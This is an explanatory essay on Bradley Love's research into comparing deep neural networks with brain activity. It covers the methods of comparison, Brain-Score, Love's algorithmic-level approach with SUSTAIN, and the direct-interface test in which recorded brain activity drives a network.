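# Brad Love on comparing AI models with brains, and whether similarity amounts to understanding

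## Love's question and how networks are compared with brains

Bradley Love is a cognitive scientist who builds computer models of how people learn categories and uses those models to interpret brain recordings. In 2004 he published SUSTAIN, a network model of category learning, with Medin and Gureckis. He worked at the University of Texas at Austin and then for many years at University College London. He joined Los Alamos National Laboratory as a senior research scientist in March 2025, according to *Bradley Love*, a short profile in The Transmitter.

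Much of Love's work on brains and machines concerns the deep convolutional neural network (DCNN), a many-layered network trained on labelled photographs to identify objects in images. Since 2014, neuroscientists have reported that activity inside these networks resembles activity in the brain regions that recognise objects. Love asks what scientists have explained when they find such a resemblance. In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) write that "correlation does not imply correspondence". The activity of a network layer may rise and fall with that of a brain region even though the two do different jobs.

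"Understanding" here can mean scientists' understanding of the brain or an AI's understanding of what it processes. The first concerns whether a model helps researchers know how people recognise a dog, and the second whether a network that outputs "dog" grasps anything about dogs. The two are easily confused, but a network could be an excellent model of visual cortex without understanding anything it processes. Love's papers on comparing networks with brains, and the replies to them, are about scientists' understanding.

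What counts as an explanation depends on the kind of description a scientist wants. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description, which Love (2020), in *Levels of biological plausibility*, illustrates with sorting a list of numbers. The computational level states the problem, which is to put the numbers in ascending order. The algorithmic level gives the steps and the representations. Bubble sort goes through the list swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats this until no swaps are needed. Quicksort picks one number, puts the smaller ones before it and the larger ones after it, and then does the same within each part. The implementation level describes the physical machine that carries out the steps.

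Bubble sort and quicksort return the same sorted list, so an observer can't tell from the output alone which one is running. An experimenter can still infer the algorithm without looking inside the machine, by varying the length of the list and recording the runtime. Doubling a long list roughly quadruples the work for bubble sort and typically a little more than doubles it for quicksort. Love compares this with response times in psychology, and he prefers to start from the algorithmic level. Object recognition poses the same difficulty. A DCNN and a person may both answer "car" but get there by different steps, so researchers look inside both.

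### The network and the visual stream

An image enters a DCNN as a grid of pixel values. The first layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The network applies each filter at every position in the image, multiplying the pixels by the weights and adding up the results. This produces a feature map, a new grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The network then sets negative values to zero. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the map and makes it less sensitive to the pattern's exact position. Each later filtering layer applies its own filters to the maps from the layer before. The final layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. The last layer has one unit for each possible label.

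A convolutional network learns its filters during training, when an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce labelling errors. AlexNet, the eight-layer network that made the approach famous in 2012, learned from over a million photographs to choose among a thousand categories. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) describes how, after such training, filters in the first layer respond to edges at particular angles, while units in later layers respond to parts of objects and, later still, to whole faces.

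The ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects, has a similar progression. It runs from V1 at the back of the brain through V2 and V4 to inferotemporal cortex (IT). V1 neurons respond to edges, while IT neurons respond to more complex shapes. Researchers can use the combined activity of IT neurons to tell a chair from a face despite large changes in position, size and angle. V4 is intermediate in both the complexity of the shapes it responds to and its tolerance of such changes.

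Engineers built some of this likeness into the networks. Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the cat's V1 that respond to a bar at one place and one angle, and others that tolerate a shift in the bar's position. The networks' filtering and pooling are modelled on those two cell types. Lindsay rightly concludes that a match between network and brain counts as evidence only if it goes beyond what engineers built in.

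Researchers measure brain activity for these comparisons in two main ways. Electrodes in an animal's cortex record the electrical spikes of single neurons or small groups to within milliseconds, but only at the sites they reach. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) works in people without surgery and covers the whole brain. It measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity by seconds, and reports one value for each voxel, a small block of tissue containing a great many neurons. Guest and Love (2017), in *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, asked how such a coarse measurement could reveal anything about what neurons represent. They used proofs and simulations to argue that it can do so only if similar images produce similar activity, both across neighbouring tissue and in the code as a whole. DCNNs mostly have this property too, although it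 breaks down in their later layers.

### Two ways of comparing them

Linear mapping treats the comparison as a problem of prediction. The researcher shows the same images to the animal or person and to the network, and then takes one recording site at a time. For each site a regression finds the weights that best rebuild its response from the units of one network layer:

predicted response to an image = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

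Here a₁ to aₙ are the activities of the layer's units for that image, and b and the weights w are the numbers to fit. The researcher then freezes the weights, predicts the site's responses to images not used in the fitting, and checks the predictions against the recordings. The held-out images matter because a layer may have tens of thousands of units, and a regression with that many weights can reproduce almost any set of responses it was fitted to. The score is usually the share of variance explained. Because a neuron's response to the same image varies from one viewing to the next, researchers often divide this score by the largest share that any model could explain.

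Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does without the fitted weights. It asks whether brain and network treat the same pairs of images as alike. For every pair the researcher computes how different the two patterns of activity are, commonly as one minus their correlation, once across the voxels or neurons of a brain region and once across the units of a layer. Take three photographs: a dog on a grey road, a cat on a red sofa, and a car on the same grey road. With invented numbers, the dissimilarities might be these:

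| Pair of images | Brain region | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Dog and car | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Cat and car | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the brain region, the two animals produce the most similar patterns, and the dog and the car the least similar. The late layer puts the three pairs in the same order. In the early layer, the dog and the car come out closest because they share a background. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, measures how well two orderings agree. The rows are compared two at a time, and the score is the number of agreements in order minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons. The late layer agrees with the brain on all three comparisons and scores 1. The early layer agrees on one and disagrees on two, so it scores −0.33. The late layer's numbers are lower than the brain's throughout, but this doesn't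 affect the score, and neither does the difference between the layer's four thousand units and the brain region's two hundred voxels.

Linear mapping can pick out the features of a layer that matter for a given neuron, but it needs many images for the fitting. RSA works with fewer images and any kind of response, but it uses all the features without reweighting them. The analyst must also choose a measure of dissimilarity. Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, point out that studies have used correlation, cosine, Euclidean distance and others, seldom for a theoretical reason, and that the choice can change which systems count as alike.

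Sexton and Love's objection applies to both methods. Each measures shared variance, the part of brain activity that one can predict from model activity or the reverse, and shared variance need not serve the task. Suppose that bright photographs raise the activity of a brain region and also of a network layer. The two will match to some degree even if neither uses brightness to name the object. (Sexton and Love's own test replaces a layer's activity with translated brain activity, to see whether the network still finds the label.)

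### The findings of 2014 and 2015

The studies that made DCNNs the leading models of the ventral stream used these two methods. For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques viewed 5,760 images of objects from eight categories on unrelated backgrounds. The team ran thousands of small candidate networks on the images and found that the better a network recognised objects, the better a linear mapping from its output predicted IT responses. The correlation was 0.55 among networks drawn at random and 0.78 among networks optimised for recognition.

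They then built a stronger, four-layer network and optimised it on a separate set of objects. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly double the figure for the best earlier model. The layer below it best predicted V4, at 51.7%. They used neural data only to fit the final regression weights. The network also predicted IT better than a hypothetical model with perfect access to every label, so knowing the categories does not by itself explain the result.

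*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) used RSA on 96 images (4,560 pairs) to compare 37 model representations, including AlexNet's layers, with human fMRI data and monkey cell recordings. For human IT, Kendall's tau rose from 0.03 at AlexNet's first layer to 0.24 at its seventh. For early visual cortex, it peaked at 0.17 at the second layer and fell to 0.06 by the seventh. No layer reached 0.26, the lowest estimate of what a true model would score given the noise in the human IT data. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte exceeded that mark only by reweighting the layers and adding features trained to separate animals, faces and bodies from everything else. In early visual cortex, HMAX, an older model based on neuroscience findings, scored 0.22, higher than any AlexNet layer.

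Güçlü and van Gerven showed the hierarchy most directly in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2014; journal version 2015). They fitted a separate linear mapping for each voxel and each of eight network layers, with 1,750 images for fitting and 120 for testing, and assigned every voxel to the layer that predicted it best. The average assignment was layer 1.8 for V1, 2.3 for V2, 3.0 for V4 and 4.9 for the lateral occipital complex, a region further along that responds to objects. These averages follow the anatomical order of the regions, although the data came from one person and only 13% of the voxels in that person's occipital cortex passed the test for better-than-chance prediction. Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues found the same order with RSA in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016).

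This pattern, in which early areas match early layers and late areas match late layers, is called the hierarchical correspondence. It persuaded people partly because researchers had struggled for decades to model V4 and IT, and now a model matched both without having been fitted to either. The order of the layers also emerged from training on photographs and labels, and it held for monkeys and people, for electrodes and scanners, and for both methods of comparison. The reliance of both methods on shared variance got less attention.

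The correspondence is still the textbook account, though newer work complicates it. Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) start from this account in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, but report that in electrical recordings from the scalps of ten people, the match with DCNNs was strong at early layers and weakened at deep ones. The match with vision transformers, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a set of patches, stayed strong throughout. This suggests that part of the old pattern is specific to DCNNs, but it does not overturn the area-by-area findings, because scalp recordings blur brain areas together.

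### Brain-Score

Once many networks could predict neural activity, researchers wanted to rank them. Brain-Score, a public platform that Martin Schrimpf began as a doctoral student at MIT, ranks them using benchmarks. *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2020) defines a benchmark as a data set together with the steps for repeating the experiment on a model and the metric for comparing the results. A model must take in images as pixels, come with a mapping from its layers to brain areas, and attempt the same tasks as the human or animal subjects. Schrimpf and colleagues regard each such model as a hypothesis about the brain that data can refute. They do not require it to be simple or easy to explain, so what they count as progress may not be the understanding Love asks about.

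By June 2025, the platform had grown to nearly a hundred data sets, and researchers had tested thousands of models on it, according to Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025). The project's MIT Quest page, *Brain-Score*, describes a second version that also covers language and can evaluate large language models.

As scores have accumulated, it has become less clear what a high score means. *Brain-Score* (2018), which introduced the platform, reported that once networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard photograph collection, further gains in object recognition brought little improvement in brain scores. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2025) similarly concluded that larger networks and more data may be enough to match human behaviour in recognising objects, but will not produce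 better models of the ventral stream.

The overall score is also hard to interpret because it is a plain average of measures that correlate only weakly with one another. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) examined 80 models on 69 of the measures and found an average correlation of 0.198. Behavioural measures accounted for 95% of the variance in the overall score and neural ones for 33%, so a network could rank as very brain-like mainly because it behaves as people do.

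Even on the neural measures alone, many models score close to the top. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found many distinct models that standard comparisons cannot separate. If quite different networks predict a region equally well, a scientist cannot tell from the score which of them, if any, works as the region does. Two recent papers propose stricter tests. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) would require a model's internal activity to be as close to a brain's as one individual's brain activity is to another's. *Only Brains Align with Brains* would accept a network as a model of V4 only if it also resembles the other visual areas to the same degree that V4 does.

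## Why Love starts from the algorithmic level

Before Love wrote about DCNNs, he studied how people learn categories, a field in which the models are small and each part has a psychological function. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, argues that scientists should begin with a model of the steps and representations behind a behaviour. From there they can work outwards to the brain and to the behaviour's purpose. He reaches this view by asking how far a scientist could get at each of Marr's levels alone.

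Suppose a scientist had only brain data, from a scanner that recorded the state of every neuron at every moment. A teacher with such scans of a whole class might still not know how to present the next lesson, and a doctor might still not know how to treat a patient's depression. Brain imaging mostly shows where something happens, so researchers first have to describe what is happening. If their description is a loose everyday idea, Love thinks the work invites comparison with phrenology, the practice of reading character from bumps on the skull.

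*Beyond Single-Level Accounts* (Cooper and Peebles, 2015) gives the example of a program that researchers trained to tell studies of "attention" from studies of "executive" function by the brain regions each study reported. The program was right 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Even from a perfect score, the researchers would have learned only where the two functions are in the brain, not how neurons carry them out.

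Behaviour alone has a different weakness, because very different accounts of memory can predict it well. Psychologists have argued for decades over how people store a category such as "bird". According to exemplar models, a person remembers individual birds and compares a new animal with all of them. According to prototype models, the person stores one average bird and compares the new animal with that. Both kinds of model predict people's choices so well that behavioural experiments haven't settled the argument.

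Many cognitive scientists now use the remaining level, the computational level, for theories of the best possible behaviour given a person's goals and surroundings. They usually work out this behaviour with Bayes's rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Love complains that such theories are under-constrained. When people depart from the predicted optimum, the theorist can change the assumed goals or surroundings until the behaviour counts as optimal. For example, a man who carries an umbrella every day in a desert is rational if he believes strongly enough that it will rain, or hates getting wet enough. *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011) sketches a proof that, without limits on the beliefs and preferences a theorist may assume, any behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality.

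In *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, Jones and Love (2011) called theorising that neglects psychological mechanism "Bayesian Fundamentalism". They recommended a "Bayesian Enlightenment" that combines rational and mechanistic considerations. Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that no such fundamentalists exist, since Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms and neural circuits and do compare rival models. *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals* (2011) agreed with Jones and Love about the goal but disagreed about where cognitive science should begin, arguing that the enlightened work depends on the abstract work they criticised.

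### Building down from optimal behaviour

One way to connect an optimal theory with real people is to weaken it. The theorist works out the ideal solution, supposes that people lack the time or memory to compute it, and looks for a cheaper approximation that makes the mistakes people make. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, turn this into a procedure called resource-rational analysis. The theorist defines the problem and its ideal solution, then proposes a set of elementary mental operations and a cost for each. The next step is to find the sequence of operations with the highest value, where

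value = expected utility of the action chosen after the computation − cost of the computation

The theorist then compares the predictions with behaviour and revises the assumptions.

In an invented case, answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has 30%. Someone who works this out exactly always answers A and is right 70% of the time. A person who can only draw samples, imagining A with 70% probability and B with 30%, is right 58% of the time with one sample (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Three samples and a majority vote raise this to about 61%. If each sample takes effort equivalent to two percentage points, one sample is worth 56 and three are worth about 55, so the person should stop after one. That person will answer A 70% of the time, a habit called probability matching that looks irrational if one ignores the effort of thinking. Griffiths and colleagues describe an analysis of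 this kind in which the best number of samples was close to one over a wide range of realistic assumptions about effort. They also derive anchoring, people's tendency to start from a first guess and adjust it too little, from the effort each further adjustment takes.

Love rejects this route because an approximation to an under-constrained theory is itself under-constrained, and because people fall short of the optimum for reasons unrelated to limited capacity. In some learning and decision tasks, more capacity or more sophisticated thinking makes people do worse, and differences between individuals can reflect their style of thinking. Capacity is also a single variable, whereas children, older adults and patients with brain damage differ in several ways at once. Distracting a healthy adult with a second task is unlikely to make that adult equivalent to any of them.

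The single-lever objection is weaker against resource-rational analysis than against the earlier models Love had in view. Griffiths and colleagues account for the time and energy thinking takes, the opportunities lost to it, and architectures with several subsystems. Their approach also explains why more thinking can be worse, since sampling past the best stopping point wastes effort. Its proponents use optimality to find hypotheses and don't claim that people are optimal. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) add an argument that Love's side also has to address. They argue that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, so researchers need a principle for narrowing the search, and rationality supplies one.

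In 2020, Love's *Levels of biological plausibility* raised a further objection. A procedure that often leaves a list out of order isn't a sorting algorithm. Similarly, an algorithm that departs systematically from the ideal solution is hardly a lower-level version of it, and another theory of the ideal might fit the algorithm's output better. Griffiths and colleagues have a partial answer, because their algorithms approach the ideal solution as the penalties for computation shrink to zero. That makes the link between the two levels principled, but the first problem remains. A theorist who can choose both the goals and the penalties has more room to fit any result, unless other experiments fix those choices independently.

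### SUSTAIN and the exceptions

Love calls his alternative "inside-out". The researcher starts with an algorithmic model, tests it against choices and response times, and then relates its parts downwards to brain activity and upwards to theories of optimal behaviour. Love's main tool for linking the model to brain activity is model-based fMRI. The researcher fits the model to behaviour, picks a quantity inside it that nobody can observe directly, and looks for brain activity that rises and falls with that quantity.

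The model in his first example is SUSTAIN, which stores categories as clusters. It starts with as few clusters as possible and compares each new item with its existing clusters. It can add a cluster when an item is surprising. One cluster may be enough for a simple category, but for a very irregular one SUSTAIN may end up with a cluster for every item, like an exemplar model. Love and Gureckis proposed in 2007 that a circuit including the medial temporal lobe (MTL) carries out this process. The MTL contains the hippocampus and is essential for remembering facts and events.

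Davis, Love and Preston (2012), in *Learning the Exception to the Rule*, tested the proposal with drawings of beetles. Volunteers in a scanner learned by trial and error which of two holes each beetle belonged to. Each of the eight beetles appeared 30 times. Six followed a rule about one feature, such as thick legs for Hole A and thin legs for Hole B, and two broke it. The experimenters told the volunteers which feature mattered and encouraged them to memorise the exceptions. The paper reports a sample of 22 people, with seven others excluded for poor performance on the exceptions, but the degrees of freedom in its behavioural tests match a sample of 15.

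During learning, people sorted the exceptions correctly 66% of the time and the rule-followers 87% of the time. In a surprise memory test afterwards, they recognised 75% of the exceptions but 45% of the rule-followers. SUSTAIN explains both results. It stores each exception in its own cluster, which the beetle later matches perfectly. But the exception also resembles the rule-followers from the wrong hole, which causes sorting errors. Rule-followers share a cluster that records their average, so none of them matches it exactly.

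Davis and colleagues took two quantities from the fitted model for each trial. Recognition strength is the total activation of all clusters when a beetle appears, and it grows with learning, especially for exceptions. Error is the gap between the model's prediction and the correct answer at feedback, and it shrinks with learning. Recognition strength tracked activity in the hippocampus and neighbouring cortex while people looked at a beetle, and error tracked activity in the hippocampus and perirhinal cortex during feedback. When the team swapped the two, using error to predict the response to the beetle and recognition strength to predict the response to feedback, the MTL effects were no longer significant at the usual threshold.

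A standard analysis, which compares average activity for exceptions and rule-followers, found no MTL difference at that threshold either. Averaging over the whole session hides a difference that changes as people learn. But the model's advantage was smaller than this suggests. When Davis and colleagues compared only correctly answered trials, the standard method produced a map much like the one for recognition strength, though it still found nothing at feedback.

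The team ran the same analysis with ALCOVE, an exemplar model. ALCOVE's recognition signal did not correlate with MTL activity, as expected of a model that treats exceptions and rule-followers alike in memory. Its error signal correlated with activity in much the same areas as SUSTAIN's. So the evidence for SUSTAIN over ALCOVE comes from recognition alone, and Davis and colleagues acknowledge that some modified exemplar models make almost the same predictions as SUSTAIN. They also warn that the method is correlational. Recognition strength also correlated with activity in reward areas, perhaps because it rises and falls with uncertainty about the category.

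Later research supports the hippocampal part of the proposal. Heffernan, Schlichting and Mack (2021), in *Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding*, found that people learn exceptions better when they see them after items that follow the rule, and a computer model of the hippocampus showed the same pattern. In *Complementary white matter networks support flexible concept learning*, people who were better at exceptions had higher scores on a scan measure of white-matter structure in several tracts, including the fornix, which carries signals out of the hippocampus. Neither finding shows that the hippocampus stores clusters the way SUSTAIN does.

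### Letting the brain choose between models

*Decoding the Brain’s Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation* (Mack, Preston and Love, 2013) used brain activity to choose between exemplar and prototype models, whereas the beetle study used a model to interpret brain activity. Twenty people learned to sort nine objects into two categories, seeing each object 20 times. They then sorted those nine objects and seven new ones in a scanner, 18 times each and without feedback. Both models fitted the choices well, and behaviour favoured one model over the other for only one of the 20 people.

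The models still differed in the steps leading to each choice. For each object, Mack and colleagues computed the "representational match", which is the sum of its similarities to everything the model has stored. The exemplar model stores individual objects, and the prototype model stores prototypes. The invented numbers below show how representational match can distinguish the models even when they predict the same choices. In this simplified version, the probability of answering "A" is the similarity to category A divided by the total similarity.

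| Object and model | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Match (total) | Chance of answering "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First object, exemplar | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 75% |
| First object, prototype | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 75% |
| Second object, exemplar | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 75% |
| Second object, prototype | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 75% |

Both models predict the same choices for both objects. But if the exemplar model is right, something in the brain should differ between the two objects, and if the prototype model is right, it should stay the same.

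The team trained a pattern-recognition program to predict each model's match values from activity across the whole brain, and tested it on data not used in training. The predictions correlated at 0.67 with the exemplar model's values and at 0.46 with the prototype model's. The main measure, mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), was also higher for the exemplar model (p = 0.0003). Individually, the exemplar model did better for 13 people and the prototype model for one, and the two tied for six.

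A flexible model might do best in such a comparison just because it is flexible, so Mack and colleagues tested the method on simulated brains of 5,000 voxels. In each, 5% of the voxels carried one model's values and the rest carried noise. The method picked out whichever model they had planted. In the real data, the exemplar model also beat a deliberately over-flexible model.

Mack and colleagues tested one set of objects on people who had already finished learning, and they say the result can't end the debate. Blank and Bayer (2022) used dot patterns and a single category in *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, and found signs of both kinds of memory. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior*, a study of concept learning in autistic adolescents, found the opposite balance, with four clusters of brain activity following the prototype model and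 one following the exemplar model. People may well store categories differently in different tasks. That would fit SUSTAIN, which can behave like either model, but Mack and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

### The assumption of continuity

Choosing a model in this way depends on what Love calls continuity between levels, which means that when the right model changes state, brain activity should change in a way researchers can detect. He thinks this amounts to little more than saying that thought depends on the brain, but it seems to me a stronger claim.

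Philosophers say that the mind supervenes on the brain, meaning that no mental state can change without some physical change. That would be true even if the brain stored its memories in a scrambled code, with unrelated patterns for two nearly identical objects. A scanner that averages over thousands of neurons might then detect no activity that matches the true model. A false model could fit the scans better because its values happened to correlate with something the scanner does detect, such as how hard each object was to classify.

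The simulated brains don't test the continuity assumption, because Mack and colleagues wrote each model's values directly into the voxels. The simulations show that the method finds the right model if continuity holds. The real data are better evidence, since a correlation of 0.67 would be surprising if the brain's code were scrambled. Guest and Love's argument that fMRI depends on similar images producing similar activity also supports continuity. Continuity is therefore a reasonable assumption for this task, though a model that fails the test might still be right. Even a model that passes has only matched the brain's activity, and Love and Sexton later called for evidence that the matched activity is used to perform the task.

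### Many algorithms, one behaviour

Some psychologists see little point in arguing over algorithms. Love quotes John Anderson's view that "All mechanistic proposals which implement the same rational prescription are the same." If countless programs give the same output, choosing one of them seems arbitrary.

Love replies that this is normal in science. Many arrangements of particles produce the same temperature, and nobody concludes that particles are arbitrary. A lower level contains more information than a higher one, so scientists need more data to determine it. Response times and brain recordings supply some of that data. This reply counters the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't guarantee that the data will single out one model. The modified exemplar models that mimic SUSTAIN are still candidates after the beetle study.

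Cooper and Peebles agree that explanations should go through the algorithmic level, and they call Love's model-based methods particularly promising. But they doubt that a separate model for each task is constrained enough. Their evidence is a 2003 study by Cooper, Yule and Fox, in which people learned to diagnose virtual patients by asking about symptoms. The researchers built a Bayesian model, a model that learns associations, and a model that tests hypotheses. Each model reproduced the main results once the researchers added suitable extras, such as a bias towards confirming evidence or fading memory.

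Cooper and Peebles therefore want models to be built within a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of interacting components, such as memory and goals, that a modeller must use for every task. Their main example is ACT-R, which Anderson himself developed. His group linked five of its modules to brain regions, then used brain data to revise the theory. ACT-R had kept a person's goal and the current state of the problem in one store. Scans suggested that changes in the goal went with activity in the anterior cingulate and changes in the problem state with activity in a parietal region, so Anderson split the store in two.

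An architecture makes it harder to add a convenient extra for each experiment, because the same extra has to work everywhere else. But Cooper and Peebles concede that an architecture doesn't normally determine how people do a particular task, and that ACT-R's map of the brain is coarse. Lieder and Griffiths also note that most phenomena have many possible explanations even within one architecture.

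### What "biologically plausible" adds

*Levels of biological plausibility* is Love's answer to a common complaint among neuroscientists, that models such as SUSTAIN are too abstract to be real. A car's brakes are real even though they are made of smaller parts. The same is true of the hippocampus, which is made of cells, and of the cells, which are made of molecules. Love concludes that no level is the real one, and that scientists should ask which description is useful for their question. No measurement is fundamental either, because behaviour, fMRI and single-cell recordings are all data for testing a theory.

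He is harsher about the phrase "biologically plausible". If researchers could tell by looking which models are plausible, he argues, they would already know how the brain works. He recalls that people praised early neural networks as plausible, although most had not been related to brain data. The same people called ACT-R implausible, even though researchers have used it to interpret brain activity during mental arithmetic. He suggests that in practice people call a model biologically plausible when it fits the data they happen to value.

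Love would replace it with model selection. Researchers would state which data they want to explain, then prefer the model that best predicts those data, with a penalty for flexibility. The penalty follows from probability. Suppose one model allows ten equally likely outcomes and another allows forty, including the same ten. If one of the ten occurs, the first model gave it a probability of 1/10 and the second gave it 1/40. Both models fit the data, but the data favour the first by four to one.

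Love's harder example compares two equally flexible models of object recognition. One is a deep network trained by backpropagation, which predicts recordings from the ventral stream well but does not account for the dendrites of pyramidal neurons, the branches where these cells receive signals. The other learns by a rule based on those dendrites but predicts the recordings poorly. Many neuroscientists would call the second more biologically plausible. But the first is the better model of activity in the ventral stream, while the second is the better model of how neurons learn. If both sets of data count equally, the models tie, and only new experiments can decide between them.

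This makes the disagreement explicit, but it still takes judgement to choose the data and decide how much each set should count, and Love accepts that theory guides these choices. They can matter a great deal, as when Brain-Score's plain average let behavioural measures dominate the ranking. A biologist may also have a good reason to insist on dendrites, for example that a model that learns as neurons do is more likely to predict what happens after an injury. On Love's view, the biologist should add the injury data to the list and see which model predicts them.

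## Testing a match by feeding brain activity into a network

Sexton and Love's direct interface tests a match by replacing a network layer's activity with brain activity. Suppose a monkey looks at a photograph of a car while electrodes record from V4. If a middle layer of a DCNN does the same job as V4, an experimenter should be able to replace that layer's activity with the V4 recording and still get the answer "car", even though the network never receives the photograph. Sexton and Love define task-relevant brain activity as the part that can drive the network to its answer in this way.

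### From recording to label

A V4 recording can't go straight into a layer, because an electrode has no fixed counterpart among the layer's units. Sexton and Love therefore fit a translation. Let D_i stand for the images and D_r for the brain activity recorded while the subject viewed them. The network is a function f that turns the images into P_i, a list of label probabilities for each image. When the experimenter splits the network at a chosen layer q, g_q computes everything up to that layer and g'_q computes everything after it:

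P_i = f(D_i) = g'_q(g_q(D_i))

A regression then finds the matrix of weights W that best rebuilds the layer's activity from the recordings:

g_q(D_i) ≈ WD_r

Each unit in the layer gets its own set of weights on the region's voxels or electrodes. Sexton and Love fitted W on seven eighths of the images. They then inserted the translated activity for the remaining eighth into layer q and ran the rest of the network:

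P_r = g'_q(WD_r)

They did this eight times, so that every image was held out once. The network's weights stayed fixed throughout, and the regression used no object labels. It predicted network activity from brain activity, the reverse of the linear mappings of 2014.

Where the photographs had a correct label, Sexton and Love scored the network's answers by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For example, given one brain pattern recorded for a horse and one for a car, the network passes the comparison if it assigns the label "horse" a higher probability for the horse pattern than for the car pattern. The AUC is the share of such comparisons the network passes, averaged over pairs of categories, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. This standard is lenient because a network can pass the comparison while giving fifty other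 labels a higher probability than "horse".

The monkeys' images did not fit the network's labels, so Sexton and Love compared the network's output for the brain activity with its output for the image itself. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL = Σ r_k ln(r_k / p_k)

Here r_k is the probability of label k when brain activity drives the network, and p_k is its probability when the image does. Suppose an image gives two labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Brain activity that produces 0.7 and 0.3 scores about 0.03, and activity that produces 0.5 and 0.5 scores about 0.22. A low score means the recording reproduces the network's response, whether or not that response is correct.

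### How a region can match one layer and drive another

A made-up example shows why this test can disagree with shared variance. Each image contains two edges. e₁ is +1 if the left edge is vertical and −1 if it is horizontal, and e₂ describes the right edge the same way. All four combinations are equally common. The network has to report whether the edges match, so the category is c = e₁ × e₂. Its early layer contains e₁ and e₂, its late layer contains c, and the steps between them multiply e₁ by e₂. A brain region has two recording channels, one carrying 3e₁ and the other c.

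| Left edge e₁ | Right edge e₂ | Category c | Channel 1 (3e₁) | Channel 2 (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | +1 |

The first channel has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. The early layer predicts the first channel perfectly. It can't predict the second by a weighted sum, because c is +1 as often as −1 whatever the value of either edge. The early layer therefore explains 90% of the region's variance and the late unit explains the other 10%, so the region counts as early when judged by shared variance.

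Substitution gives the opposite result. W can drive the late layer just by copying the second channel, and the network is then right 100% of the time. Driving the early layer requires both edges. W can recover e₁ by dividing the first channel by three, but e₂ is uncorrelated with both channels, so its best linear estimate is its average, 0. The network therefore multiplies e₁ by 0 for every image and performs at chance.

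However, the region does contain e₂. Multiplying the sign of the first channel by the second channel recovers it, but a linear W can't multiply channels together. A layer can therefore fail the test even when the region has all the information, because the information is in the wrong form for a linear translation.

### All regions drive late layers best

Sexton and Love reanalysed recordings that other groups had already published. Sexton and Love (2021), in *Directly interfacing brain and deep networks exposes non-hierarchical visual processing*, the preprint of the study, list the details:

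| Data set | Subjects | Images | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic Object Decoding (fMRI) | 5 people | 1,200 from 150 categories | V1 to V4, lateral occipital complex, one face area and one place area |
| BOLD5000 (fMRI) | 3 people | 1,916 from 958 categories | Early visual cortex as a single region, lateral occipital complex and three scene areas |
| Macaque recordings | 2 monkeys | 3,200 of 64 objects in 8 categories | V4 (88 sites) and IT (168 sites) |

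The network was VGG-16, which has thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks, followed by three fully connected layers. Sexton and Love chose it because its design is simple, its accuracy is near human level, and published work had matched it with human and monkey data. They trained a version that takes images of 64 by 64 pixels.

In both fMRI data sets, the network recognised unseen images best when brain activity entered at a late layer. This held for every region, including V1. In the monkeys, V4 and IT both gave the lowest KL divergence at late layers. None of the three data sets showed the hierarchical correspondence.

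Sexton and Love also ran a standard shared-variance analysis on the macaque recordings, using the same network and Brain-Score's procedure for predicting each electrode. The analysis reproduced the usual pattern, with V4 closest to earlier layers and IT closest to later ones. Since neither the recordings nor the network changed, the disagreement with earlier research comes from the method of comparison.

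Their explanation is much like the one in the invented case. Most of the activity in an early region follows simple properties of the image, and this dominates any measure of shared variance. The activity also carries a smaller signal about the object's category, which a late layer can use. On images without faces, the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, drove recognition about as well as the lateral occipital complex did, so it carries information about more than faces.

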